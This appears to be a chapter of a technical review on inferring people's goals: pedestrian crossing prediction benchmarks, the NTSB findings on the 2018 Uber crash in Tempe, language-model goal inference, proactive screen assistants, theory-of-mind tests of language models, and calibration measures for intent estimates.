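Intention is the hardest of these to score. Rasouli and colleagues' original intention model was 79 per cent accurate, but 77 per cent of the pedestrians in PIE were labelled as intending to cross, so always answering "yes" would do nearly as well if the test clips had a similar mix. The labels are also observers' opinions, since nobody asked the pedestrians what they intended.

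### Looking further ahead, and in other cities

A warning of one or two seconds is often too short for a car to stop. In *GLANCE-LT*, Vinkestijn and You (2026) calculate that a surprised driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from speeds of 30 to 70 km/h. A computer can react faster, but the car still takes time to brake. Of the 40 papers on crossing prediction that they surveyed, only 14 tested predictions more than two seconds ahead, and only seven reached four seconds.

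Predicting further ahead requires different evidence. Four seconds before the event, movement is a weak cue, since 38 per cent of PIE's crossers are moving towards the road, compared with 30 per cent of non-crossers. Head direction is more informative, since 73 per cent of crossers have their head turned to the road, compared with 37 per cent of non-crossers. About 27 per cent of the clips at this range end in a crossing. By Bayes' rule, seeing someone move towards the road raises the probability of a crossing to 32 per cent, while seeing their head turned to the road raises it to 42 per cent.

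GLANCE-LT tries to use such evidence through a vision-language model. It works like this:

1. It arranges eight frames in a grid, with a red box around the pedestrian in each.
2. A prompt asks the model to check seven cues: head and gaze, waiting, movement, crossing place, traffic light, other people, and the car's speed, which the prompt gives in words.
3. The model answers yes or no, and the probability it gives to "yes" rather than "no" becomes the score.
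4. In the combined version, the program averages this score with one from TrEP, an earlier network that uses only the pedestrian's position in the image and the car's speed.

Vinkestijn and You fine-tuned the vision-language model on PIE clips from two to four seconds before the event. They retrained several earlier predictors on the same range, including TrEP and ViCross, which also uses a vision-language model. They tested all the models on other PIE clips and on JAAD, which was not in the retrained models' training data. The table gives the AUC at each time before the event.

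| Model | Tested on | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrEP | PIE | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| TrEP | JAAD | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| ViCross, retrained | PIE | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViCross, retrained | JAAD | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| GLANCE-LT, vision-language model only | PIE | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| GLANCE-LT, vision-language model only | JAAD | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
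| GLANCE-LT with TrEP | PIE | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GLANCE-LT with TrEP | JAAD | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

On PIE, the combined model still ranks pedestrians well four seconds ahead. On JAAD, every model does much worse, and at three and four seconds TrEP is no better than guessing. JAAD doesn't record the car's speed, so Vinkestijn and You estimated it from the video. They think the estimates are unlikely to explain the drop, because TrEP scored the same on PIE with estimated speeds as with measured ones.

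The retrained ViCross shows how misleading accuracy can be. Its AUC on JAAD was below 0.5 at every prediction horizon, yet its accuracy four seconds before the event was 0.70, the highest of any model tested. It scored well there because it predicted almost no crossings and 66 per cent of the people in those clips didn't cross. In the clips one second before the event, half the people crossed, and its accuracy was 0.46. A buyer shown only the 0.70 might well choose this model, although it would miss most of the people who step out.

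GLANCE-LT's advantage on JAAD is less certain than it looks in the table. Only 59 JAAD clips reach back four seconds, and about 20 of them include a crossing. An AUC of 0.63 on so few clips has a standard error of about 0.08, so it could be due to chance. The car's speed was again the most useful cue. The vision-language model predicted crossings two seconds ahead on PIE with an AUC of 0.64 when the prompt mentioned no cues, 0.87 when it mentioned only the speed, and 0.86 when it mentioned all seven cues.

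Training on data from more places helps only if the model can use what those places have in common. Landry and Akhloufi trained TrajFusionNet+ on PIE and JAAD together, leaving out speed because JAAD lacks it. The model's AUC on PIE fell from 0.91 to 0.84. Most of that loss came from leaving out speed, which lowered the AUC to 0.86 even without combining the datasets. On JAAD, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and missing speed data can't explain that drop because JAAD never had any. Developers who move a car to a new city should therefore test its predictor on local recordings before relying on it.

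### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A test car run by Uber's self-driving division hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h) and killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software predicted at each moment.

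The software assigned goals according to whether it classified an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It generally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It also gave no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, though it could predict a crossing from her speed and direction if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software ignored where the object had been.

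| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
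| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time. She was walking across the road throughout, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the evidence that she was crossing. In Bayesian terms, it kept replacing its posterior with a prior that gave no weight to her goal of crossing there. Uber's staff knew that people sometimes crossed away from crosswalks. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people doing this, and their training covered it.

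The delay left the car too little distance to stop. The software limited how hard and how suddenly the car would brake. Within those limits, stopping from that speed takes about 42 metres, by a simple calculation that ignores processing time. The car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before it hit her, but only about 22 metres away at 1.2 seconds, when the software detected the danger. The software was designed to then wait another second before braking, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over.

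A better predictor of the kind tested on PIE and JAAD might not have helped, because those models start from a box around someone already known to be a pedestrian, and the software never classified this woman as one. A safer design would predict paths under several classifications at once, weight them by probability, and keep the object's past positions regardless of which classification was correct.

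Uber later changed the software so that it kept past positions, could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere, and no longer delayed braking. When Uber ran its own simulation on the crash data with these and other changes, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The simulation doesn't separate the effect of the new goal from that of the other changes.

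Poor prediction was only part of what went wrong. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her, and it criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, partly to avoid radar interference. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with that braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but it suggests that a car can prevent many such deaths by braking in the last second and a half, without estimating where the person wants to go. Inferring the person's goal would mainly let the car slow down earlier and more gently, and a designer should keep emergency braking in case the inference is wrong.

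## Inferring intent with language models

The software in the Tempe car assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk because its designers hadn't provided one. Language models learn from text about people doing everyday things, such as crossing roads and booking restaurants, so they can often suggest a goal that no designer listed. Many are too slow to predict what a pedestrian at a kerb will do, but they suit goals that take minutes to reach, such as making tea or finishing a report.

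Engineers use language models to infer intent in two ways. They can describe what a person has done and ask the model directly what she wants. Or they can ask it what a person would probably do under each candidate goal, compare the predictions with what she did, and update the probability of each goal with Bayes' rule.

### Asking for the goal or asking for the behaviour

A simpler method is to ask the model directly which goal the person has. Gusmão and colleagues tried this on their blocks task and published samples of a model's reasoning. In one, the person had put block A on S and then C on A, and the model correctly chose the goal that included both placements. In another, given a single action, the model narrowed 21 possible goals to 8. In a third, it worked out a way to shorten the list but then selected every goal anyway, so a model's answer doesn't always follow from its explanation,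 even when the explanation is sensible.

As an example of the other approach, suppose the woman has filled the kettle and now takes a bowl out of the cupboard. The candidate goals are tea, coffee and soup. The robot uses a language model to estimate how likely this step would be under each goal, and gets 0.6 for soup and 0.05 for each of the drinks (the numbers are invented). With equal priors, the posterior for soup is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. If this household rarely eats soup and the prior for soup is only 0.05, the same step raises its probability to 0.39.

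This takes at least one question per goal, but a designer can check the priors and the predicted behaviour separately. When a direct answer is wrong, the designer can't easily tell which of them caused the error.

The second approach replaces the planner in inverse planning with a language model. The designer doesn't have to list every possible state of the kitchen or compute Q for every action. But the predictions no longer follow from costs the designer stated, so they may be wrong in ways that are hard to anticipate.

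A language model can also supply the inputs to inverse planning without doing the inference itself. One input is the list of options a person could have chosen. When a designer writes that list, the choice of options can change the result, as Bobu and colleagues showed with routes round an obstacle. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), a language model generates the alternatives to what the person did, a second language component rates each option for desire, risk and physical effort, and a conventional cognitive model does the inference.

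*MindZero* combines the two approaches differently. It trains a language model to give the probabilities directly, and the training signal comes from a planner's estimates of how likely the person's actions are under each hypothesis (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*).

### A robot that can't see its partner's goal

Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues tested the second approach on a robot arm that builds a small structure with a person (*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, August 2026). The person and the robot take turns placing nine coloured pieces in a 4 by 4 by 4 grid. Each has a picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and neither can see the other's. The structure has to match both pictures.

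The robot considers four possible pictures for the person and starts with a probability of 0.25 for each. It then works like this:

1. For each candidate picture, a language model (GPT-5.4 nano) lists moves that a person with that picture might plausibly make.
2. A second prompt compares each list with the person's actual moves and scores how well they fit.
3. The program treats the scores as likelihoods and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule.
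4. The language model uses the new probabilities to choose a subgoal and propose a move.
5. An ordinary rule-based program checks that the piece is available, fits in the space and has something underneath it. If not, it returns the reason and the language model tries again.

Five graduate students each worked with this robot and two others. One of these used the same system without steps 1 to 3, and the other used a policy trained in simulation with reinforcement learning. Before the experiment, the students' average trust score was 68.6.

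| Robot | Students who finished | Average steps | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with goal inference | 5 of 5 | 5.2 | 84.9 |
| Language model without goal inference | 5 of 5 | 6.4 | 81.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 of 5 | 10.2 | 57.1 |

The last robot's average of 10.2 steps includes four attempts that students abandoned in frustration, so it doesn't measure completion time. Inferring the goal saved 1.2 steps on average, which is encouraging, but with only five people it could easily be chance. The average probability of the correct picture rose after each update, but each task had only two updates.

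The reinforcement-learning robot failed even though, in simulation, two such policies finished the task together every time, in an average of five steps. Two language-model players succeeded in only 60 per cent of simulated attempts. The policies had learned by playing with each other, which probably gave them habits that people don't share. A high score with a simulated partner is therefore weak evidence that a robot can work with a person.

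The method may count early moves more than once, which could make it overconfident. Step 2 scores the person's whole history of moves, and step 3 may multiply that score by a belief that already reflects the earlier moves. Suppose the first two moves favour one picture over another by three to one, and the next two favour neither. The odds should stay at three to one, but multiplying would raise them to nine to one. Mangalindan and colleagues leave calibrated estimates of uncertainty to future work.

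### Combining words and actions

The students could also talk to the robot, and what a person says is often better evidence of her goal than her first few moves. The robot can apply Bayes' rule to a sentence as it would to any other action, by estimating how likely she would be to say it under each goal.

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, did this for a two-player version of the maze with gems, keys and locked doors. A human player wants one of four gems. A robot helps by fetching keys and opening doors, and the human can give it an instruction at the start. An observer who sees and hears both players computes

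P(g | u, a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(g) × P(u | plan for g) × P(a₁ | plan for g) × … × P(aₜ | plan for g)

where u is the instruction and each a is what the two players do at one step. A planner works out the best joint plan for each gem and supplies the action probabilities, using noisy rationality with β = 1. For the instruction, the program picks out the parts of the plan that the human would need to mention, such as handing over a key. It then asks GPT-3 Curie, an early language model, how probable the actual sentence is as a way of requesting them.

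In one maze, the human asks, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" She could reach the green gem without help, and the red gem is closer to a red door. Her request therefore makes the yellow and blue gems more likely goals before anyone has moved. The players' later movements show which of the two she wants.

Ying and colleagues showed 20 such scenes to 120 people, half of whom saw the instruction. The table shows how much probability, on average, the model and the people assigned to the true goal.

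| Observer | Before any movement | Midway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, words and actions | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model, actions only | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| People, words and actions | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People, actions only | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |

The instruction made the most difference at the start, when a robot has the most time to adjust its own plans. By the end, the actions alone were nearly as informative as the actions and instruction together. The correlation between the model's estimates and people's was 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without.

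However, these scenes were controlled, because the researchers wrote the instructions themselves and decided in advance which actions were worth mentioning. The model also assumes that the speaker has the most efficient plan in mind and doesn't forget to mention part of it. Ying and colleagues noticed that its estimates could become inaccurate when the human stood still for a few extra time steps, as people often do in kitchens.

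A follow-up, *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), turned the observer into an assistant called CLIPS, which uses a person's actions to interpret vague or incomplete requests and help with them. If the woman says "Can you get me one of those?" while holding a teabag, this kind of system could work out that she needs a mug. In the gem maze and a simulated household, CLIPS identified goals much more accurately than either GPT-4V, a 2023 model, or inverse planning from actions alone.

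When the only evidence is what a person says, a language model can supply all the likelihoods. Ghose and colleagues describe a dialogue method that works this way, called GOOD, which they used for comparison. It prompts a language model to play the user under each candidate goal, and raises the probability of the goals that make the user's actual words more likely.

### Watching a screen: when to step in

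Software assistants face a similar problem when they watch someone work on a computer or phone and offer help before the person asks. They have to decide whether to help at that moment and work out what the person is trying to do. An assistant can be good at one and bad at the other. Three benchmarks from 2026 test these abilities: Tang, Tang and colleagues' *ProAgentBench*, Chai, Tang and colleagues' *PIRA-Bench* and Yan, Ding and colleagues' *Act2Intention*.

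| Benchmark | Data | Best score for when to step in | Best score for what the user wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProAgentBench (February 2026) | 28,528 events on computers | 64.4% correct (DeepSeek-V3.2); 74.0% after training on the data (Llama-3.1-8B) | 38.2% correct (Qwen3-Max); 42.1% after training on the data (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| PIRA-Bench (March 2026) | 100 sequences of phone and computer screens | 1.7 false suggestions per sequence that called for none (Seed-1.8) | F1 of 56.6 out of 100 (Gemini-3.1-Pro) |
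| Act2Intention (August 2026) | 72,511 intentions on phones | Not tested | 54.2% correct on the type of the next intention (Llama-3.1-8B after training on the data) |

ProAgentBench uses recordings of more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students, with a screenshot every second. Such continuous recording has drawbacks for the people recorded. The benchmark counts the moments when people turned to an AI model as the moments when they needed help. The model being tested gets the previous five minutes of the recording and predicts whether the person needs help, yes or no.

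The published scores imply that people sought help at about half the test moments, so a model that always offered help would be right about half the time. Several models came close to always offering it. GPT-4o-mini identified 96 per cent of the moments when people wanted help, but only 53 per cent of its offers were correct. DeepSeek-V3.2 identified 81 per cent, and its scores imply that it would also have interrupted people at about half of the other moments.

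In ordinary work, people need help much less than half the time. If they needed it at one moment in 20, only about 8 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.2's offers would be welcome at those error rates. That figure is probably too low, because Tang and colleagues deliberately compared moments when people sought help with similar-looking moments when they didn't. Even so, a score from a balanced test is a poor guide to how annoying an assistant would be.

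Training on 741 examples from real recordings raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 57.3 to 74.0 per cent, while training on the same number of synthetic examples raised it only to 62.1 per cent. One reason may be that language models don't imitate the rhythm of human work well. People's requests for help came in bursts with long gaps between them, and their burstiness was 0.79 on a scale where 0 means random timing and 1 is the maximum. When a language model decided at the same points whether to ask for help, the burstiness was 0.17.

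PIRA-Bench tests restraint with sequences of aimless scrolling and app-switching that call for no suggestion. Its restraint score is 1/(1 + ln(1 + n)), where n is the average number of false suggestions per sequence. By this formula, Seed-1.8's score of 50.4 per cent means about 1.7 false suggestions per sequence, compared with 0.04 for people. GPT-5.2 made about eight when it worked from ten screenshots at a time with no other memory. It made 2.6 when it used a program that keeps a list of the user's unfinished tasks and lets the model do nothing when a screen seems meaningless.

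Models can also be too reluctant to help. In *PASK*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 3,936 turns of transcribed speech, about 42 per cent of which called for help. Claude-Haiku-4.5 was right on 93 per cent of the turns that called for silence, but on only 39 per cent of those that called for help. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 91 and 32 per cent, although it interrupted too readily on ProAgentBench. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will speak up or stay quiet consistently across settings. The prompt and the type of input seem to matter a great deal.

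IntentFlow, a model that the same researchers had trained on similar data, had the best average of the two scores in that April 2026 test, at 84.2 per cent. Gemini-3-Flash was next with 80.8 per cent, but its score fell from 86 per cent in the first four turns to 71 per cent by turns 57 to 60. An assistant that runs all day would face much longer sessions. A separate question is how many unwanted interruptions a useful suggestion is worth, which depends on how much each interruption disrupts the user.

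### Watching a screen: what the user is after

On ProAgentBench, the best model without extra training, Qwen3-Max, identified the type of help people wanted 38.2 per cent of the time. Information retrieval makes up 35 per cent of the recorded AI use, so a program that always gave that answer would do almost as well if the test has a similar mix. Tang and colleagues conclude that it is easier to tell when people need help than what they need, but the raw percentages aren't comparable because the timing question has only two possible answers and the other has several.

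Storing each user's past behaviour as a network of linked facts raised the tested models' average accuracy from 31 to 40 per cent in identifying the type of help needed.

Models tested on PIRA-Bench have to make specific suggestions, such as booking a table at a restaurant that came up in a chat. The F1 score combines precision and recall, so a model has to find the right suggestions without adding wrong ones. Gemini-3.1-Pro had an F1 score of 56.6, compared with 93.9 for people. The final score is F1 multiplied by the restraint score. The best model on this measure was Seed-1.8, which scored 28.05, while people scored 90.35.

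Much of the difficulty comes from irrelevant screens. When Chai and colleagues removed them, 92 per cent of GPT-5.2's suggestions were correct, compared with 51 per cent when they were included. Its recall was about 84 per cent either way. The model was therefore good at finding what the user might want from relevant screens, but it also inferred intentions from irrelevant ones.

The gap between models and people calls for some caution, because nobody asked the users what they intended. Three observers judged each sequence, and an intention counted as correct if at least two of them named it. The benchmark also pairs every sequence with three invented user profiles, so the same search for housing might lead to buying a luxury flat or renting a cheap one. People's high score therefore mainly reflects agreement among observers.

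Act2Intention has better evidence of what users wanted. In the spring of 2024, a phone manufacturer collected logs from 90 people, who typed a short statement of their intention when they switched apps. This produced 13,149 intentions. Language models generated another 59,362 for training, but all the tests use the ones people typed.

One task is to divide a stream of taps and swipes into separate intentions and describe each one. After training, two small models divided the stream perfectly, but they could have done so just by learning to split it wherever the app changed, because the input names the app and people stated their intentions when they switched apps. The descriptions were only moderately close to what users had written, with a similarity of at most 0.50, where 1 means the same.

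The other task is to predict what the user will do next, from about 120 types of intention. Llama-3.1-8B was right 54.2 per cent of the time after training on the task, and Qwen-max, the best model without that training, was right 48.5 per cent of the time. The closed models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones might do better. Some errors are probably unavoidable, because people often haven't decided what to do next. Yan and colleagues don't address when to make a suggestion. Their prototype shows one whenever the phone wakes up, and acts on it only if the user agrees.

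### Do language models keep track of what people believe?

To interpret the woman's movements correctly, a language model has to take into account what she knows, including whether she has noticed that someone moved the kettle. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's beliefs and goals theory of mind, and often test it with stories about false beliefs. In the best-known story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. The correct answer is that Sally will look in the basket, because she doesn't know the marble has been moved.

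The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and did better than them on irony. But false-belief stories are common in the text that models learn from, so a model might just recognise the pattern. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made small changes to the stories that should alter the answer, such as making a mislabelled bag transparent so that the character could see inside. GPT-3.5 often failed to adjust. The review also gives a more charitable explanation, that many of these errors come from a poor grasp of physical facts, such as what someone can see through a transparent object.

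More recent tests are designed to rule out memorised answers. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (February 2026), Muchovej, Royka and colleagues found that GPT-4o came close to people's judgements on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of what someone would do also often disagreed with its inferences about that person's mental state. This suggests that the two approaches at the start of this section could give different answers about the same person, which is a problem for anyone choosing between them. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be more consistent.

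*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt et al., 2026) uses a game that is unlikely to appear in training data. Two players must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one is a chef, the other a gardener, and the words are "oven", "spade", "herbs" and "time". If both know each other's jobs, "herbs" is the natural choice. If only the chef knows the other's job, the gardener has no reason to think of cooking, so both should pick "spade". If neither knows, both should pick "time".

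In this July 2026 test, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations. Most of the 14 models did so only 20 to 30 per cent of the time in the second, often because the better-informed player ignored what the other didn't know. When neither player knew the other's job, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about the other player's knowledge. Its success is good evidence that at least one model can track what each of two players knows, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the word lists, which may have given it an advantage.

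A model may also identify someone's belief correctly and then fail to use it. For example, it may correctly answer "Where does she think the kettle is?" but not "Which way will she walk?" *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) measures this gap by subtracting a model's accuracy on questions about using mental states from its accuracy on questions about identifying them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists three possible explanations for such a gap: the model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it unprompted, or its representation of the belief may not be connected to its choice of action. The survey notes that researchers have found representations of beliefs inside models, but that this doesn't show whether the models act on them.

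In another October study, *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested separately how well language models infer an opponent's beliefs and how well they act on them. The models played repeated hide-and-seek with two hiding places against programs whose beliefs the researchers could read exactly. GPT-5.4's reports of what its opponent believed were less accurate than always answering 50 per cent. In 54 test decisions, it chose the best action 36 times when it relied on its own reports and 52 times when the researchers gave it the true beliefs. In this game at least, its main weakness was inferring beliefs rather than acting on them. The opponents were simple programs, so people might be easier or harder to read.

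The same study found that training could improve a model's play without making its reported beliefs accurate. A seeker only has to know which hiding place is more likely, so estimates of 51 and 95 per cent lead to the same move, but a robot deciding whether to block the kettle would need an accurate probability.

A program can make the task easier by recording who saw what. Liao and colleagues built a system around GPT-4o that keeps a separate record of the events each person saw, heard or took part in. It scored 92.6 and 95.0 per cent on two tests of reasoning about people in videos and text. In 50 further scenarios where objects were moved while a character wasn't looking, adding the separate records raised accuracy about the character's belief from 22 to 99 per cent. The system correctly identified the object's real location every time, with or without them. In the kitchen, the robot would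 record that the woman was out of the room when the kettle moved, and leave that event out when asking the language model what she will do. A real robot would have to judge from its cameras what she had seen, whereas the scenarios came with a clean list of events.

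## Testing whether an estimate can be trusted

Before a robot crosses the kitchen because it estimates a 0.89 probability that someone wants the kettle, its builders should find out how often estimates like that are right. They can record people in several real kitchens, ask each person afterwards what she was trying to do, and compare her answer with the robot's estimate at every moment. They need to ask because people don't always end up where they wanted to go.

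### Accuracy, and how early it comes

Accuracy here is the share of moments at which a method gives the true goal the highest probability. An average over the whole walk is misleading, because almost any method can identify the kettle once the woman's hand is on it. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) instead reports accuracy at each tenth of the path. The best of its four models ranked the true goal first 14 per cent of the time after a tenth of the path, 36 per cent halfway and 59 per cent after nine-tenths. The figures were almost the same for agents that were not in the training data (12, 36 and 60 per cent). A robot that needs two seconds to clear the way should be judged by its accuracy two seconds before the person arrives.

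How early human observers can identify someone's goal gives some idea of how early a correct estimate is possible. Qian, Kryven and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling human intention inference in continuous 3D domains*, showed 80 people recordings of someone reaching for one of 18 objects on a table. They stopped each recording 20 to 80 per cent of the way through and asked which object the person wanted. When the person was standing at a clear table, viewers were nearly always right after seeing 80 per cent of the recording. Half of them correctly identified an easy object in the middle at the halfway point. When the person had to reach round a transparent barrier, viewers almost never identified one of the objects behind it. A designer who expects a robot to be right much earlier than this should have a good reason, such as knowing the person's habits.

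### Calibration

A system is calibrated if the goals to which it gives a probability of 70 per cent turn out to be the true goal about 70 per cent of the time. To check this, a tester sorts the estimates into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.7 to 0.8, and compares the average probability in each bin with the share that came true. The expected calibration error summarises the result:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share true in bin b − average probability in bin b|

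where n_b is the number of estimates in bin b and N is the total. *ICMAPE* (2026), which is about learning agents and not people, includes a clear example. Its estimates between 0.7 and 0.8 averaged 0.76 and came true 74 per cent of the time, and its overall error was 0.0065. But just over half of all its estimates were below 0.1. A system that considers many goals makes a lot of easy estimates of this kind, and they can hide poor calibration in the high bins, which are the ones a robot acts on.

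The tester also needs enough people. With 100 separate visits in the 70 per cent bin, chance alone would typically move the observed share by 4 or 5 percentage points. Thirty estimates from one second of one walk don't count as 30 visits, because either all of them are right or all of them are wrong.

Good calibration on average can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose that when a robot is 70 per cent confident about a person's intention, it is right 80 per cent of the time for adults and 40 per cent of the time for children, and that a quarter of these estimates are about children. The robot is right 70 per cent of the time overall, but it is badly overconfident about children. Testers should therefore check calibration separately for each group of people the robot will meet.

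If a system is consistently overconfident, its builders can correct its probabilities afterwards. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes a system that infers which target a computer user is steering towards. Its developers tuned it on 1,968 cursor movements with known targets, then applied isotonic regression, which replaces each probability with the frequency observed in test data without reversing the order of the probabilities. The correction works only if new users behave like those in the data.

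Calibration isn't enough by itself. A robot that ignored the woman and always reported how often people go to each place would be perfectly calibrated and no use. The Brier score rewards both calibration and informative estimates:

Brier = Σ (p(g) − o(g))²

Here o(g) is 1 for the true goal and 0 for the others, so a perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2. After the woman's first step to the left, the probabilities of 0.69, 0.22 and 0.09 score 0.15 if she wants the kettle and 1.35 if she wants the fridge. Giving each goal a probability of 1/3 scores 0.67 whichever one she wants.

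For safety, the worst moments matter more than the average. Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, propose two ways to measure how a method performs at these moments. One is the average probability it assigns to the true goal in the worst tenth of moments. The other is the share of moments at which it assigns a probability of at least 0.92 to a wrong goal. Their own method learns from recordings how people move towards a goal. When tested on pedestrians at intersections it had not seen, it ranked the true goal first at 65.7 per cent of moments, compared with 57.1 per cent for a neural-network classifier.

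Both measures are worth adopting, but their published results are inconsistent. The paper reports that the classifier was confidently wrong at 51.2 per cent of moments, which is impossible if it was wrong at only 42.9 per cent. The paper also reports that WoRD was confidently wrong at 17 per cent of moments. The true goal would then have had a probability of at most 0.08 at those moments, so its average probability over the worst tenth of moments should also be at most 0.08, but the paper gives 0.26. These results are therefore weak evidence of how much safer the new method is.

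### When the true goal isn't on the list

Every test so far assumes that the true goal is one of the candidates. *GRAIL* (2026) says that much of the field makes the standard assumption of a closed, known list of goals, and that handling unlisted goals requires additional tools. Because the robot divides all its probability among the listed goals, the best-fitting one can get a high probability even when none explains the woman's behaviour well.

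A tester can check for this by deleting the true goal from the list and running the recordings again. Anschel and Keren did so in a simple simulated world, leaving three wrong candidates. In all 200 trials, a method based on a separate motion filter for each goal was completely confident in a wrong goal by the end of the walk. WoRD did much better, reaching a confidence of 0.9 in only 3 per cent of trials, but its average confidence in its top choice was still 0.80. A robot that acted on any probability above 0.5 would usually have acted on a wrong goal.

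One remedy is to add an entry to the list of goals that covers everything the designer didn't think of. In the kitchen, suppose this "unlisted goal" has a prior of 0.1 and makes left, straight on and right equally likely. The kettle, the sink and the fridge have priors of 0.3 each, and β is 1. As before, the extra costs are the same at every step.

| Her moves | Kettle | Sink | Fridge | Unlisted goal |
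|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Left | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Left, right | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Left, right, left, right | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| The same four moves again | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Left, left, left | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The unlisted goal gives the four alternating moves a probability of (1/3)⁴, or about 0.012. The kettle and the fridge each give them 0.0036, and the sink gives them 0.0020. All three listed goals therefore predict her behaviour worse than random guessing would, so the probability of the unlisted goal rises. Without it, the kettle and the fridge would each have a probability of 0.39, and the estimate would not show that the woman might be pacing while on the phone.

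The result depends on β. At β = 0.3, the same four moves raise the probability of an unlisted goal only to 0.12, because a low β makes erratic behaviour such as pacing fairly likely whatever the person's goal. The result also depends on the prior probability of an unlisted goal, which a designer could estimate from recordings as the share of visits in which people wanted something that wasn't on the list.

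The last row of the table shows a case that this method misses. Suppose the woman's glasses are on a shelf just past the kettle. As she walks straight towards them, the probability that she wants the kettle rises to 0.93, and the probability that she has an unlisted goal falls to 0.04. The robot would keep the kettle clear and might stop in front of the shelf. An unlisted goal is detectable only when it makes people behave in ways that the listed goals don't predict.

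### Treating β as confidence in the model

In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) found a way to detect such misfits without an extra goal. β normally describes how reliably a person chooses good actions, but they treat it as a measure of how well the robot's model explains the person's current behaviour. If she appears to be acting irrationally, the most likely reason may be that the robot doesn't know about her goal or about something in her way.

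Their robot is a small drone that has to fly across a room where someone is walking. It flies at up to 0.25 metres a second in each direction and she walks at about 1, so it has to plan ahead because it can't simply dodge. It works like this:

1. It starts with a probability for each of about ten values of β, spaced so that each is a fixed multiple of the one before.
2. After each movement, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. Values of β that made the movement likely gain, and the others lose. If the person has several possible goals, it updates every combination of goal and β together.
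3. Between updates, it moves the probabilities slightly back towards equality, so that old evidence gradually counts for less.
4. It predicts where the person could be at each future moment, averaging over the values of β. When low values dominate, the prediction spreads out in all directions.
5. It searches for a quick route and rejects any point where the probability of a collision at that moment is above 1 per cent.

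In a version of the kitchen example, the robot considers the three listed goals and three equally likely values of β (0.1, 1 and 3). If the woman takes four steps left, the probability of β = 3 rises to 0.78, and the robot predicts another step left with a probability of 0.87. If she goes left, right, left, right, the probability of β = 0.1 rises to 0.79, and the robot gives each possible next move a probability of about a third. It can't tell what she is doing, but its predictions now reflect that uncertainty, so it can leave her more room.

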